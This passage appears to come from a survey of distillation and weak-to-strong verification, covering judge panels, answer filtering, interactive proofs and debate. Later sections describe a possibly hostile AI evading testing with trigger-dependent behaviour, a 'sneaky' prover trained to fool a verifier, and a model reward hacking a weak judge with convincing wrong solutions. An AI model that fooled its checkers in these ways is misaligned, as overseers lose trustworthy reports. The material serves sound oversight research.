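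Kim, Garg and colleagues also used some models' answers as a key for grading the others. This overrated weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the key were marked correct, and underrated stronger ones, because correct answers that differed from the key were marked wrong. This is a serious problem for a weak learner that judges its own teacher, because if it keeps only the answers it agrees with, it discards all the disagreements, where nearly all of its gain would come from.

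Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a panel of judges loses through shared errors. Each judge had to pick the better of two responses. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. The correlation between judges was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, adding more judges with this correlation would never make the panel equivalent to more than five independent ones.

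| Panel | Accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Majority vote, RewardBench | Majority vote, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Five open and six frontier models | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The first two columns of figures are for RewardBench, a general collection of response pairs, while PKU-SafeRLHF covers safety. On RewardBench, the three frontier models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They still gave the best majority vote because they made so few errors. On the safety pairs, where single judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, though with 300 pairs the difference could be chance.

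Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company, but the error correlation between frontier and open models was only 0.07. Using a different type of judge doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. Some of the apparent shared error may be disagreement among the human raters who supplied the labels.

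### Combining many weak verifiers

A plain vote gives good and poor verifiers equal weight. A pass from the first check in this section multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 3, and a fail divides them by 7. A check that passes 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones should multiply those odds by only 1.2 for a pass and 0.8 for a fail.

Weighting verifiers this way requires their pass rates, which normally means having labelled data. Weaver, a system that Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, estimates the rates mostly from how often the verifiers agree. If a share $r$ of answers is right and two verifiers err independently, then

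$$\Pr(\text{both pass}) = r\,a_1a_2 + (1-r)\,b_1b_2$$

Two checks like the first one would each pass 72% of answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass the same answer 52% of the time, but the formula gives 59%. The excess shows that the verdicts depend on something in common, which the method assumes is correctness. With many verifiers, there are enough such equations to estimate every rate. Weaver needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate $r$.

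Saad-Falcon and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write 100 answers to each question, then used 33 judges and reward models (models trained to score responses) to choose one. They averaged the results over four tests.

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Average score from ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
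| A perfect verifier | 91.9% |

If two verifiers both favour long answers, the method treats their agreement as evidence that they are accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, and they attribute this to shared biases on hard questions. They tested only how well the method chooses answers and did not train a student on the chosen ones, so the large gain may not carry over to training.

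### Whether the student benefits

Cleaner data doesn't always produce a better student. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to turn a teacher's reasoning traces into training data. To compare filters, they generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1. For each filter, they trained a 7B model on 31,600 of the answers that passed. They report each model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science, with standard errors of about half a point.

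| Filter | Mathematics data | Programming data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all 63,200 answers | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Agreement with the majority | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Approval by a GPT model | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |

Both checks did better than keeping a random half on programming data, but worse on mathematics and science data. No filter the team tried clearly beat keeping everything, so they trained their final model on 1.2 million unfiltered examples.

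Their other experiments give a mixed picture:

- **Student size.** An earlier version of the dataset used answer keys and test runs. Without this verification, a 7B student improved from 41.9 to 45.0, but a 32B student fell from 64.5 to 62.1.
- **Tests written by a model.** GPT-4o-mini wrote tests for the teacher's programs. Students trained on programs that passed did slightly worse on all three programming benchmarks than students trained on a random sample.
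- **Reading the answer.** A rule-based program for comparing answers with the key kept 83,000 examples, and a language model doing the same job kept 114,000. The second set produced the better student, with 44.0% against 22.7% on AIME 2025. A strict program can reject right answers that are written in an unexpected form, although the larger dataset may also have helped.
- **Questions without a checkable answer.** Removing proof questions lowered the average from 41.9 to 39.4. Most of the drop was in programming, where the results varied a lot, so this is weak evidence that proofs are valuable.

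The choice of teacher mattered more than any of the answer filters. Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B, which scores slightly lower, raised the student's average score by 1.9 points on programming data and 2.6 on mathematics data. Guha and colleagues also compared one answer per question with 4 or 16 answers to correspondingly fewer questions. The results were broadly similar, though one answer was best for mathematics. Repeated sampling can therefore enlarge a dataset when questions are scarce, and it also produces the answers needed for a vote.

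Voting worked well in a legal task. DeepSeek-R1 classified 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, five times each. Of the 10,000 resulting traces, 8,300 agreed with the majority answer and 7,360 agreed with expert labels, so at least 940 of the traces kept by voting were wrong. Yet students trained on the majority-filtered and expert-filtered traces scored 81.9% and 82.8% respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both beat their teacher's 73.9%. Before training, the student had scored 27.1%.

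### Losing the hard problems

Filters can help less than expected because they change which questions the student sees. Suppose half of the questions are easy and the teacher gets 95% of them right, while it gets only 45% of the hard half right. Its overall accuracy is again 70%. Filtering with a perfect answer key would reduce the share of hard questions from 50% to 32%, and the partial check from the start of this section would reduce it to 40%. Overall, 87.5% of the answers the partial check keeps would be correct, but fewer than 2% of the easy ones would be wrong, compared with 29% of the hard ones.

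*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a set of problems on which this loss was severe. Only 768 traces were correct, and these already covered every problem the teacher could solve unaided, so more sampling could not enlarge the set. Training the student on these traces raised the number of attempts scoring 6 or more on five test problems from 20 to 29, but the average score rose by only 0.07 and the student often failed to finish its answers.

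The alternative in that work is to repair failed traces by inserting a hint where the teacher stops making progress. Filtering was still useful, since removing traces with generation faults improved the best scores. Removing 219 traces that made no progress even with the strongest hints mainly helped the student finish.

*Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) gives an example of repair. Asked for the perimeter of a 3-by-2 rectangle, a model multiplies the sides and answers 6. A filter would discard this trace. The repaired version keeps the mistake, adds that the product is the area, then sums the four sides and gets 10. The student sees how to recover from an error, but the repair requires someone to know that the correct answer is 10.

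In an early experiment for *ResearchMath-14K*, a 4B student trained on the teacher's unfiltered traces produced degenerate text and hallucinations. The team read 100 traces and found 25 in which the teacher had not even attempted the problem. The teacher also often invented citations. A trainer can look for both faults and filter on them even when nobody can judge the mathematics.

### Weighting instead of discarding

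The teacher's own confidence is the easiest check to use because it comes with every answer. Filtering by confidence removes low-confidence answers but keeps confident mistakes. A trainer can also give low-confidence examples less weight instead of setting a cutoff.

Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples*, worked out what the weight should be for image classifiers. If the teacher's label is wrong with probability $p$, the weight is

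$$w = \frac{1}{1+p(d-1)}, \qquad d = \frac{\text{loss on the wrong label}}{\text{loss on the true label}}$$

The distortion $d$ is the factor by which a wrong label would inflate the student's loss. Suppose the student gives the true class a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.1. The losses are 0.223 and 2.303, so $d$ is about 10.3. If the teacher is wrong 30% of the time on such images, the average loss is 0.7 × 0.223 + 0.3 × 2.303, or 0.847. Multiplying by a weight of 0.263 brings the average back to 0.223, the loss with the true label. If the teacher were wrong 5% of the time, the weight would be 0.68.

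In practice nobody knows $p$ or $d$ for an unlabelled image, so Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate them from a small set of labelled images on which teacher and student were similarly confident. They also cap the weight at 1, because the formula gives a larger weight when the student already leans towards the teacher's wrong label, which would push the student further towards the mistake. Even with the cap, a mistake that teacher and student share can still count in full.

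The method improved students on several image benchmarks. In *Distilling What Matters*, Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) apply selection by confidence to language models. In one of their tests, a 7B teacher improved a 3B student by a median of 4% where the teacher was confident and by 0.5% where it was not. Their method uses forward KL for tokens on which the teacher is at least as confident as the student and reverse KL for the others. It can also skip an update when the teacher is unusually unsure and the student isn't. They measure confidence by running each model several times with random parts of the network switched off and seeing how much its predictions change.

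Switching between divergences produced modest gains. Averaged over five pairs of models, it scored 20.1 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, against 19.8 for the best fixed method. Its main advantage was reliability, since it was never more than 0.2 points behind the best method for any pair.

### Learning when to trust the teacher

A teacher's internal activations can contain better evidence of a mistake than its stated probabilities. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to estimate the chance that an answer is correct, using the teacher's activations at the answer's last token. They keep the highest-scoring answers. All their experiments are weak-to-strong, meaning that the teacher is weaker than the student.

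For general knowledge, the trust function was trained on one labelled set of multiple-choice questions and applied to five others. The OLMo teacher answered 43.1% of the test questions correctly, and the Qwen teacher 52.6%. All the trained students in each column had the same number of training examples.

| Labels used for training | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random selection of the teacher's labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
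| Labels with the highest teacher confidence | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Labels on which two weak teachers agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Labels chosen by a reward model | 78.4% | 86.1% |
| Labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Filtering made a large difference for OLMo and a small one for Qwen, whose student already did well with randomly chosen labels. For Qwen, filtering by confidence or by agreement was slightly worse than not filtering.

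Of the labels the filter selected, 98% were correct for general knowledge and 95% for chess puzzles, but only 69% for a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. The teacher solved just 6.9% of the chess test puzzles. If the training puzzles were similar, the filter must have discarded more than nine tenths of the teacher's moves to reach 95% accuracy.

The filter kept mostly easier puzzles, yet the largest student did better with them (44.1%) than with true labels on randomly chosen puzzles (39.9%). Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested whether easiness was the reason. They chose random labels for puzzles of the same difficulty, which helped the two smaller students but not the two larger ones. When they replaced the moves chosen by the trust function with the official solutions, the largest student scored almost the same (43.6%). So its advantage came mainly from something about the selected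 puzzles other than their difficulty rating, and hardly at all from the few percent of labels that differed from the official solutions. Losing hard puzzles is evidently not always harmful, at least when plenty of puzzles remain.

Trust functions have two practical limits. They need some labelled questions in the same format, because a function trained on one format works less well on another. They also need access to the teacher's activations, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide.

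Uzunoğlu and colleagues also show how to choose a cutoff from a small labelled sample. If $n$ sampled answers score above the cutoff and a share $\hat r$ of them is wrong, then with probability $1-\delta$ the true error rate is at most

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 500 answers above the cutoff, 4% of them wrong and $\delta$ = 5%, the limit is 9.5%. With 100 answers it would be 12% even if none were wrong, so a trainer who wants to guarantee an error rate below 10% needs at least 150 answers. In their example, 16.1% of the pool remained with a target of 10%, and the actual error rate stayed below the target. The guarantee holds for a cutoff fixed in advance but weakens when a trainer tries many cutoffs on the same sample.

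## Proof protocols that let a weak verifier trust a strong prover

A learner can find out more by questioning the teacher than by filtering answers the teacher has already given, even when the learner could never have produced those answers itself. Computer scientists study this as an interactive proof, in which a strong prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier tests it with random questions. The prover can easily answer them if the claim is true, but will almost certainly get one wrong if it is false.

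In a well-known example, the verifier is colour-blind. The prover claims that two balls, which look the same to the verifier, have different colours.

1. The verifier holds up one ball in each hand.
2. Behind their back, the verifier tosses a coin and swaps the balls if it lands heads.
3. The verifier shows the balls again and asks whether they have changed places.
4. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepts the claim if the prover was right every time.

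A prover who sees two colours always answers correctly. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, so a false claim has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of passing 20 rounds.

Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means no prover, however clever or dishonest, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Soundness holds for every possible teacher, whereas everyday filters work only if the teacher's mistakes are of a kind they can catch.

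Someone who can't read eye photographs could test a medical model in the same way, by shuffling two sets of photographs that the model supposedly can tell apart and checking whether it can separate them again. Passing would show that the model detects some difference between the sets, but not that it names the diseases correctly.

Interactive proofs also work for much harder claims. A verifier with limited time can check any answer that a computer could find with a moderate amount of memory, even if finding it takes far longer than the verifier could wait. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE.

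### Verifying a rule learned from data

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, applied the idea to rules learned from data. They call it PAC verification, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The verifier can draw random labelled examples and wants a rule $h$ that is nearly as good as the best one in some class $H$:

$$L(h) \le \min_{h' \in H} L(h') + \varepsilon$$

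$L(h)$ is the share of cases on which the rule $h$ is wrong, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error the verifier will tolerate. With an honest prover, the verifier must end up with a rule within that limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. With any other prover, it may reject, but the probability that it accepts a worse rule must be at most $\delta$. The honest prover must also be able to finish its part in a reasonable time.

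The verifier can easily check the left side of the inequality by trying the rule on a modest number of labelled examples. If the class is known to contain a nearly perfect rule, this is enough. Otherwise the verifier also needs to know how well the best rule in the class would do, because an error of 15% could be excellent for one problem and poor for another. Trying every rule to find out would amount to learning without the prover's help.

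Goldwasser and colleagues solve this with a certificate of loss, which is evidence that no rule in the class can do much better than the prover's. Suppose a blood test predicts illness when the reading is at or above some cutoff, and the prover recommends a cutoff of 50.

1. The prover claims that this cutoff is wrong for 12% of people. It adds that 6% of all people are ill with a reading below 50, and that another 6% are healthy with a reading of 50 or more.
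2. The verifier draws random people whose diagnosis it knows and checks that the cutoff is wrong for about 12% of them.
3. It checks that each of the two groups makes up about 6% of the sample. With 2,200 people, its estimate of each share would be accurate to about one percentage point.
4. It concludes that every cutoff is wrong for at least about 6% of people. A cutoff of 50 or higher misses everyone in the ill group, and a cutoff of 50 or lower gives a false alarm for everyone in the healthy group.

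A prover that exaggerates the groups to excuse a bad cutoff fails at step 3. The certificate guarantees only that the recommended cutoff has at most about twice the lowest possible error, so it can't rule out a cutoff with an error of 7%.

For a single cutoff, verification saves no samples, because learning a cutoff takes no more samples than verifying one. It does save samples for a rule made of $d$ separate cutoffs, one for each of $d$ ranges. Learning such a rule takes a number of samples proportional to $d$, but the verifier needs only about $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 cutoffs, learning takes on the order of 10,000 samples, while the verifier needs on the order of 100.

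The verifier can manage with so few because it tests whether the sample as a whole fits the proportions the prover claimed, rather than estimating each group's share separately. The birthday problem shows why this can work. Among 23 people, there is an even chance that two share a birthday, and the chance is higher if some birthdays are more common than others. Coincidences in a small sample therefore reveal whether a distribution is more uneven than claimed. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification in general is closely related to tests of this kind.

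### Borrowing the prover's access to data

Another of Goldwasser and colleagues' protocols is for a prover with a better kind of data, rather than more of it. Their example is functions of $n$ bits with few Fourier terms, which means that when the function is written as a weighted sum of parities, only a few of the weights are nonzero. The hidden parity of 20 bits discussed earlier has a single term.

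If some of the labels are wrong, nobody knows an efficient way to find a hidden parity from random examples, and cryptographers assume none exists. Someone who can choose the inputs can find it easily. They can flip one bit and see whether the answer changes, then repeat this on many inputs and take a majority vote to correct for the wrong labels.

In the protocol, only the prover can choose inputs. The verifier has random labelled examples and uses some of them as hidden test questions.

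1. The verifier takes a few labelled inputs, secretly picks one bit position and flips that bit in each of them.
2. It adds the altered inputs together in every combination, bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0, which produces a much larger set of points. It describes this set to the prover without revealing which inputs it started from.
3. For every point and every bit position, the prover flips that bit and reports the function's value.
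4. When the prover flips the secret position, the verifier's original inputs reappear among the points. The verifier knows their labels, so it compares them with the prover's answers and rejects if any differ.
5. Otherwise, the verifier works out which parities might have large weights. For each bit position, it takes a vote over all the points on whether flipping that bit changes the parity. This requires the parity's values at the unflipped points, so the verifier tries every possible set of values for the few points that generate the others.
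6. After many rounds, the verifier estimates the weight of each candidate parity from its own random examples. The weighted sum is the learned rule.

A wrong candidate does no harm, because its estimated weight will be close to zero. To mislead the verifier, a dishonest prover would have to hide an important parity, which requires many false answers.

Suppose there are 100 bits and the verifier wants every parity that matches the function, or its opposite, on at least 75% of inputs. The published bounds require 16 labelled inputs per round. These generate up to 65,536 points, so the prover has to answer about 6.6 million questions. If it lies in more than an eighth of the answers for some bit position, the verifier has at least a 1 in 800 chance of catching it per round. About 5,300 rounds give 99% confidence, and the verifier uses about 85,000 labelled inputs before it starts step 6. Neither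 side has to search through the 2¹⁰⁰ possible parities.

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class of rules for which verification takes about as many samples as learning. In the hard case, every correct label is "yes", and each rule wrongly answers "no" on a different half of the possible inputs. A rule's error is how often inputs from that half come up. To check that a rule is nearly the best, the verifier has to learn so much about these frequencies that the prover hardly saves it any samples.

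### Limits on the saving

Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved a limit on the saving. They measure the complexity of a class by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For a single cutoff, $d$ is 1, because no cutoff can call the lower of two readings ill and the higher one healthy. A verifier with random labelled samples needs at least

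$$m \ge \frac{C\sqrt d - c}{\varepsilon^2}$$

of them, where $C$ and $c$ are positive constants and $\varepsilon$ is again the tolerated extra error. Learning takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$, so a prover can reduce the number of samples by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ at most.

To see where the bound comes from, suppose the class can label $d$ points in every possible way. If the labels are fair coin tosses, every rule is wrong half the time, but if the coins are slightly biased, some rule does slightly better. The verifier can't trust the prover to say which is true, and just telling the two possibilities apart takes about $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

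Mutreja and Shafer also found a protocol that matches the bound's dependence on $d$ for rules made of $d$ intervals on a line. The prover sends a table of how the data are distributed over many short pieces of the line. The verifier tests the table against its small sample, then uses the table to find a rule. The protocol removes the factor of two in the earlier guarantee.

In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) made the number of examples the verifier needs independent of the number of input bits for functions with few Fourier terms. The verifier needs a number of examples polynomial in $t/\varepsilon$ to find the $t$ largest terms. If a function depends on only $k$ of its inputs, the verifier needs on the order of $2^k$ examples, regardless of the total number of inputs.

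| Class of rules | Samples to learn alone | Samples to verify |
|---|---|---|
| d cutoffs | about d | about √d, for at most twice the best error |
| d intervals | about d | about √d |
| t Fourier terms | no efficient method known | polynomial in t and 1/ε |
| Goldwasser and colleagues' hard class | about d | about d |

Gur and colleagues also show that if the honest prover has unlimited computing power, the verifier needs only a constant number of labelled examples for any class. This doesn't conflict with Mutreja and Shafer's bound, because Gur and colleagues assume that a fixed function determines every label, whereas the hard cases behind the bound have partly random labels.

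Newer work makes the protocols more practical. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) replaces the live exchange with a certificate that the prover makes once and any user can check later. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025), the verifier recalculates a small random subset of the prover's results, which reduces its computation from the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

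All these protocols require the verifier to have some true labels of its own. The hospital that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had in mind has images and questions but no reference answers, so it couldn't use the protocols. A hospital with a few hundred labelled images could in principle, but the existing protocols only cover classes of models far simpler than a neural network that reads photographs.

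### Safe distillation from an untrusted AI

The LessWrong post *safe distillation with a powerful untrusted ai* applies interactive proofs to distillation. A person has a trusted but slow source of answers, $g$, which could be human judgement. A powerful AI that may be hostile supplies a fast function, $f$, meant to copy $g$. The person can consult $g$ during a testing period but not once $f$ is in use. The function $f$ might differ from $g$ on an input $x^*$ where a wrong answer would be catastrophic, such as whether a new weapon would ignite the atmosphere.

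The input $x^*$ is chosen at random, and the person doesn't know which input it is. The person must flag $x^*$ if $f$ gets it wrong. But if $f$ is a perfect copy and the AI was honest throughout, the person may flag at most 1% of all inputs, since constant alarms would be useless. By the theorem, the person can succeed with probability above 98% if the inputs have $n$ bits for large enough $n$ and $g$ belongs to a known family of functions that can be described in $n^2$ bits and evaluated quickly.

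1. During testing, the person asks $g$ about $n^3$ random inputs. Call every function in the family that fits all these answers a survivor.
2. The AI states how many survivors there are and gives an interactive proof of the number. IP = PSPACE guarantees that such a proof exists.
3. When $f$ is in use, the AI must prove for each new input $x$ that more than 99% of the survivors agree with $f(x)$.
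4. The person flags the input if the AI can't do this, or if it has ever failed a proof.

The method works because nearly all survivors are close to $g$. A function that disagrees with $g$ on at least $1/n$ of inputs passes all $n^3$ tests with probability about $e^{-n^2}$. The family has only $2^{n^2}$ functions, so probably no such function survives. So on almost every input, at least 99% of the survivors agree with $g$. If $f$ differs from $g$ on one of these inputs, at most 1% of the survivors agree with $f$, and the AI would have to prove something false.

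For step 3, the person can use a standard protocol by Goldwasser and Sipser. The person gives the AI a random condition that only a few survivors should meet. The AI has to produce a survivor that meets it and agrees with $f(x)$, which the person can check by running that function. A suitable survivor usually exists if 99% of survivors agree with $f(x)$, and usually doesn't if under 1% do.

The person doesn't need to understand how $f$ works, because the protection comes entirely from the $n^3$ trusted answers and the AI's proofs. But the post's argument gets the share of false alarms down to 1% only when $n$ is at least 10,000, which would mean querying $g$ a trillion times.

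The author lists several other limits. The AI has to keep supplying proofs while $f$ is in use, and some of them require extremely hard computations. The theorem covers only one dangerous input, $x^*$, and assumes that it is random, whereas a hostile AI would choose it. The author thinks that extending the theorem to more inputs might be easy. Nobody has built the system. The assumption about $g$ is also open to doubt. The author concedes that human values as a whole may be too complicated for a short description, but thinks that merely acceptable behaviour might have one. The assumption that $x^*$ is random matters most in practice, because hidden behaviours in a student can depend on a trigger that random testing would almost never hit.

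### Training models to write checkable solutions

Mathematical protocols give the prover exact rules to follow. For ordinary text, researchers have instead tried to train models to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In an early experiment at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, set a large model against a small one on school mathematics. Each round had two phases:

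- The small verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using known answers.
- The large prover then trained in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned one for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.

The sneaky solutions then became training material for the next verifier, which made it harder to fool.

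Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions in 45 seconds each. When the prover was trained only to get answers right, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately. After the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as before training, even though the prover solved far more problems. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder to judge, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

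Training went well when the verifier had between 0.1% and 1.6% of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at 0.01%. A verifier as large as the prover didn't get harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the prover's work at all, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

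Training a prover to write checkable solutions made it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that Kirchner and colleagues' prover solved about 60% of the problems, while one trained only on correctness solved 80%. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by dividing the work between a solver, which learns to find answers, and a separate translator, which keeps each answer but rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. In their own tests with a small, older model, accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the older way.

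Kim and Lee acknowledge that the older method may have done badly partly because the prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They also didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check. Still, the approach would suit teaching, since the best way to find an answer is often not the best way to explain it. Both methods need correct answers during training, so it is unclear how well the skill carries over to subjects where nobody has them.

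### Debate before a weaker judge

Developers can also set two provers against each other instead of training one to be clear. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies a verifier that must choose between two rules, each defended by its own prover. A dishonest prover can behave just as an honest one would if its rule were true, and the verifier can't catch it until it sees a labelled example on which the rules differ. If the rules differ on 1% of cases, that takes about 100 random examples on average. A verifier that could look up the right label for any case it chose could start with one on which the rules differ.

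Debate relies on a similar shortcut. In Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each system has a reason to point out exactly where the other is wrong, so the judge doesn't have to check everything. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer with no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most people who use a chatbot are in the same position as the judge in consultancy. In the experiments it reviews, judges do worse with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

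In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the test problems itself. In the debate version, the model both wrote a solution and played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The writer's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results and to train a third model for comparison.

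| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. The difference later in training matters more. With the judge alone, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. A developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate for debate, which may explain part of the delay in the decline but not the higher peak.

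The critic could also exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won nearly every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also keeps the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a weak judge, without training any of the models. The judge had to decide whether a stronger model's program or puzzle solution was correct. They scored the judge by averaging its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones.

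| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |

In the three pairs with large gains, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, and a simpler one is that the more capable pairs did better.

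The critic helped mainly by getting the judge to reject wrong solutions it would otherwise have approved, which makes a critic useful for cleaning training data. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a trainer could ask for only one criticism per answer.

People may benefit from debate more reliably than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%,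 a drop that could be due to chance.

Even after the debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A learner who adopted every verdict would pick up many false beliefs. Combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase in accuracy on those, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

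Discussion among the judges could make their answers worse. When copies of the same AI model deliberated, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the correct minority was more confident. With a mixture of different models, the pattern reversed.

### Accepting a proof without understanding it

The colour-blind verifier is convinced that the balls have different colours but still can't tell which one is red. Computer-checked proofs can similarly leave mathematicians convinced that a theorem is true without understanding why.

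On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced it with the AI model Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no version written for human readers. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proves the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and declared "full confidence" in the proof (quoted in Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

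The checks followed four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's core. A person has to answer the first question, but the statement is short, and none of the questions requires anyone to follow the argument.

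Mathematicians can now use the theorem in their own work without worrying that it is false. They don't yet know why it is true, which ideas in the 17 million lines are essential, or whether those ideas would solve other problems. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share. Their objection is about what mathematicians want from a proof, and it gives no reason to doubt the theorem.

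A learner who wants to solve the next problem unaided needs to understand the proof as well as have the certificate. Torres summarises comments by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that extracting the proof's ideas will take years.

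## Copying the teacher's text or being graded by the teacher

After choosing a teacher, a developer must still decide who writes the training text and which divergence will measure the disagreement between teacher and student. Both choices affect what the student learns, including which of the teacher's mistakes.

The usual argument for letting the student write is that it practises recovering from its own mistakes. Without that practice, one slip may spoil everything after it. If the student slips at one token in 10,000 and each slip spoils the rest of the answer, a 1,000-token answer contains 0.1 slips on average but about 50 spoiled tokens. Song and Zheng trace this argument to older work on imitation learning, where the worst-case damage grows with the square of the task's length. Correcting the student's own text slows that growth if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes.

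Developers usually use reverse KL with student-written text and forward KL with teacher-written text. Several experiments from 2026 varied the two choices separately. For new facts and new mistakes, the direction of KL mattered more than who wrote the text.

### How the student's own probability slows learning

Take one point in an answer where a model can either end a list or continue it. Let $p$ be the student's probability of ending the list there and $q$ the teacher's (the distillation loss earlier used these letters the other way round). The student has one logit for each option, and the difference between the two logits is the log-odds, $z = \text{logit}\,p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With two options, the divergences are

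$$F = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \qquad\qquad R = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

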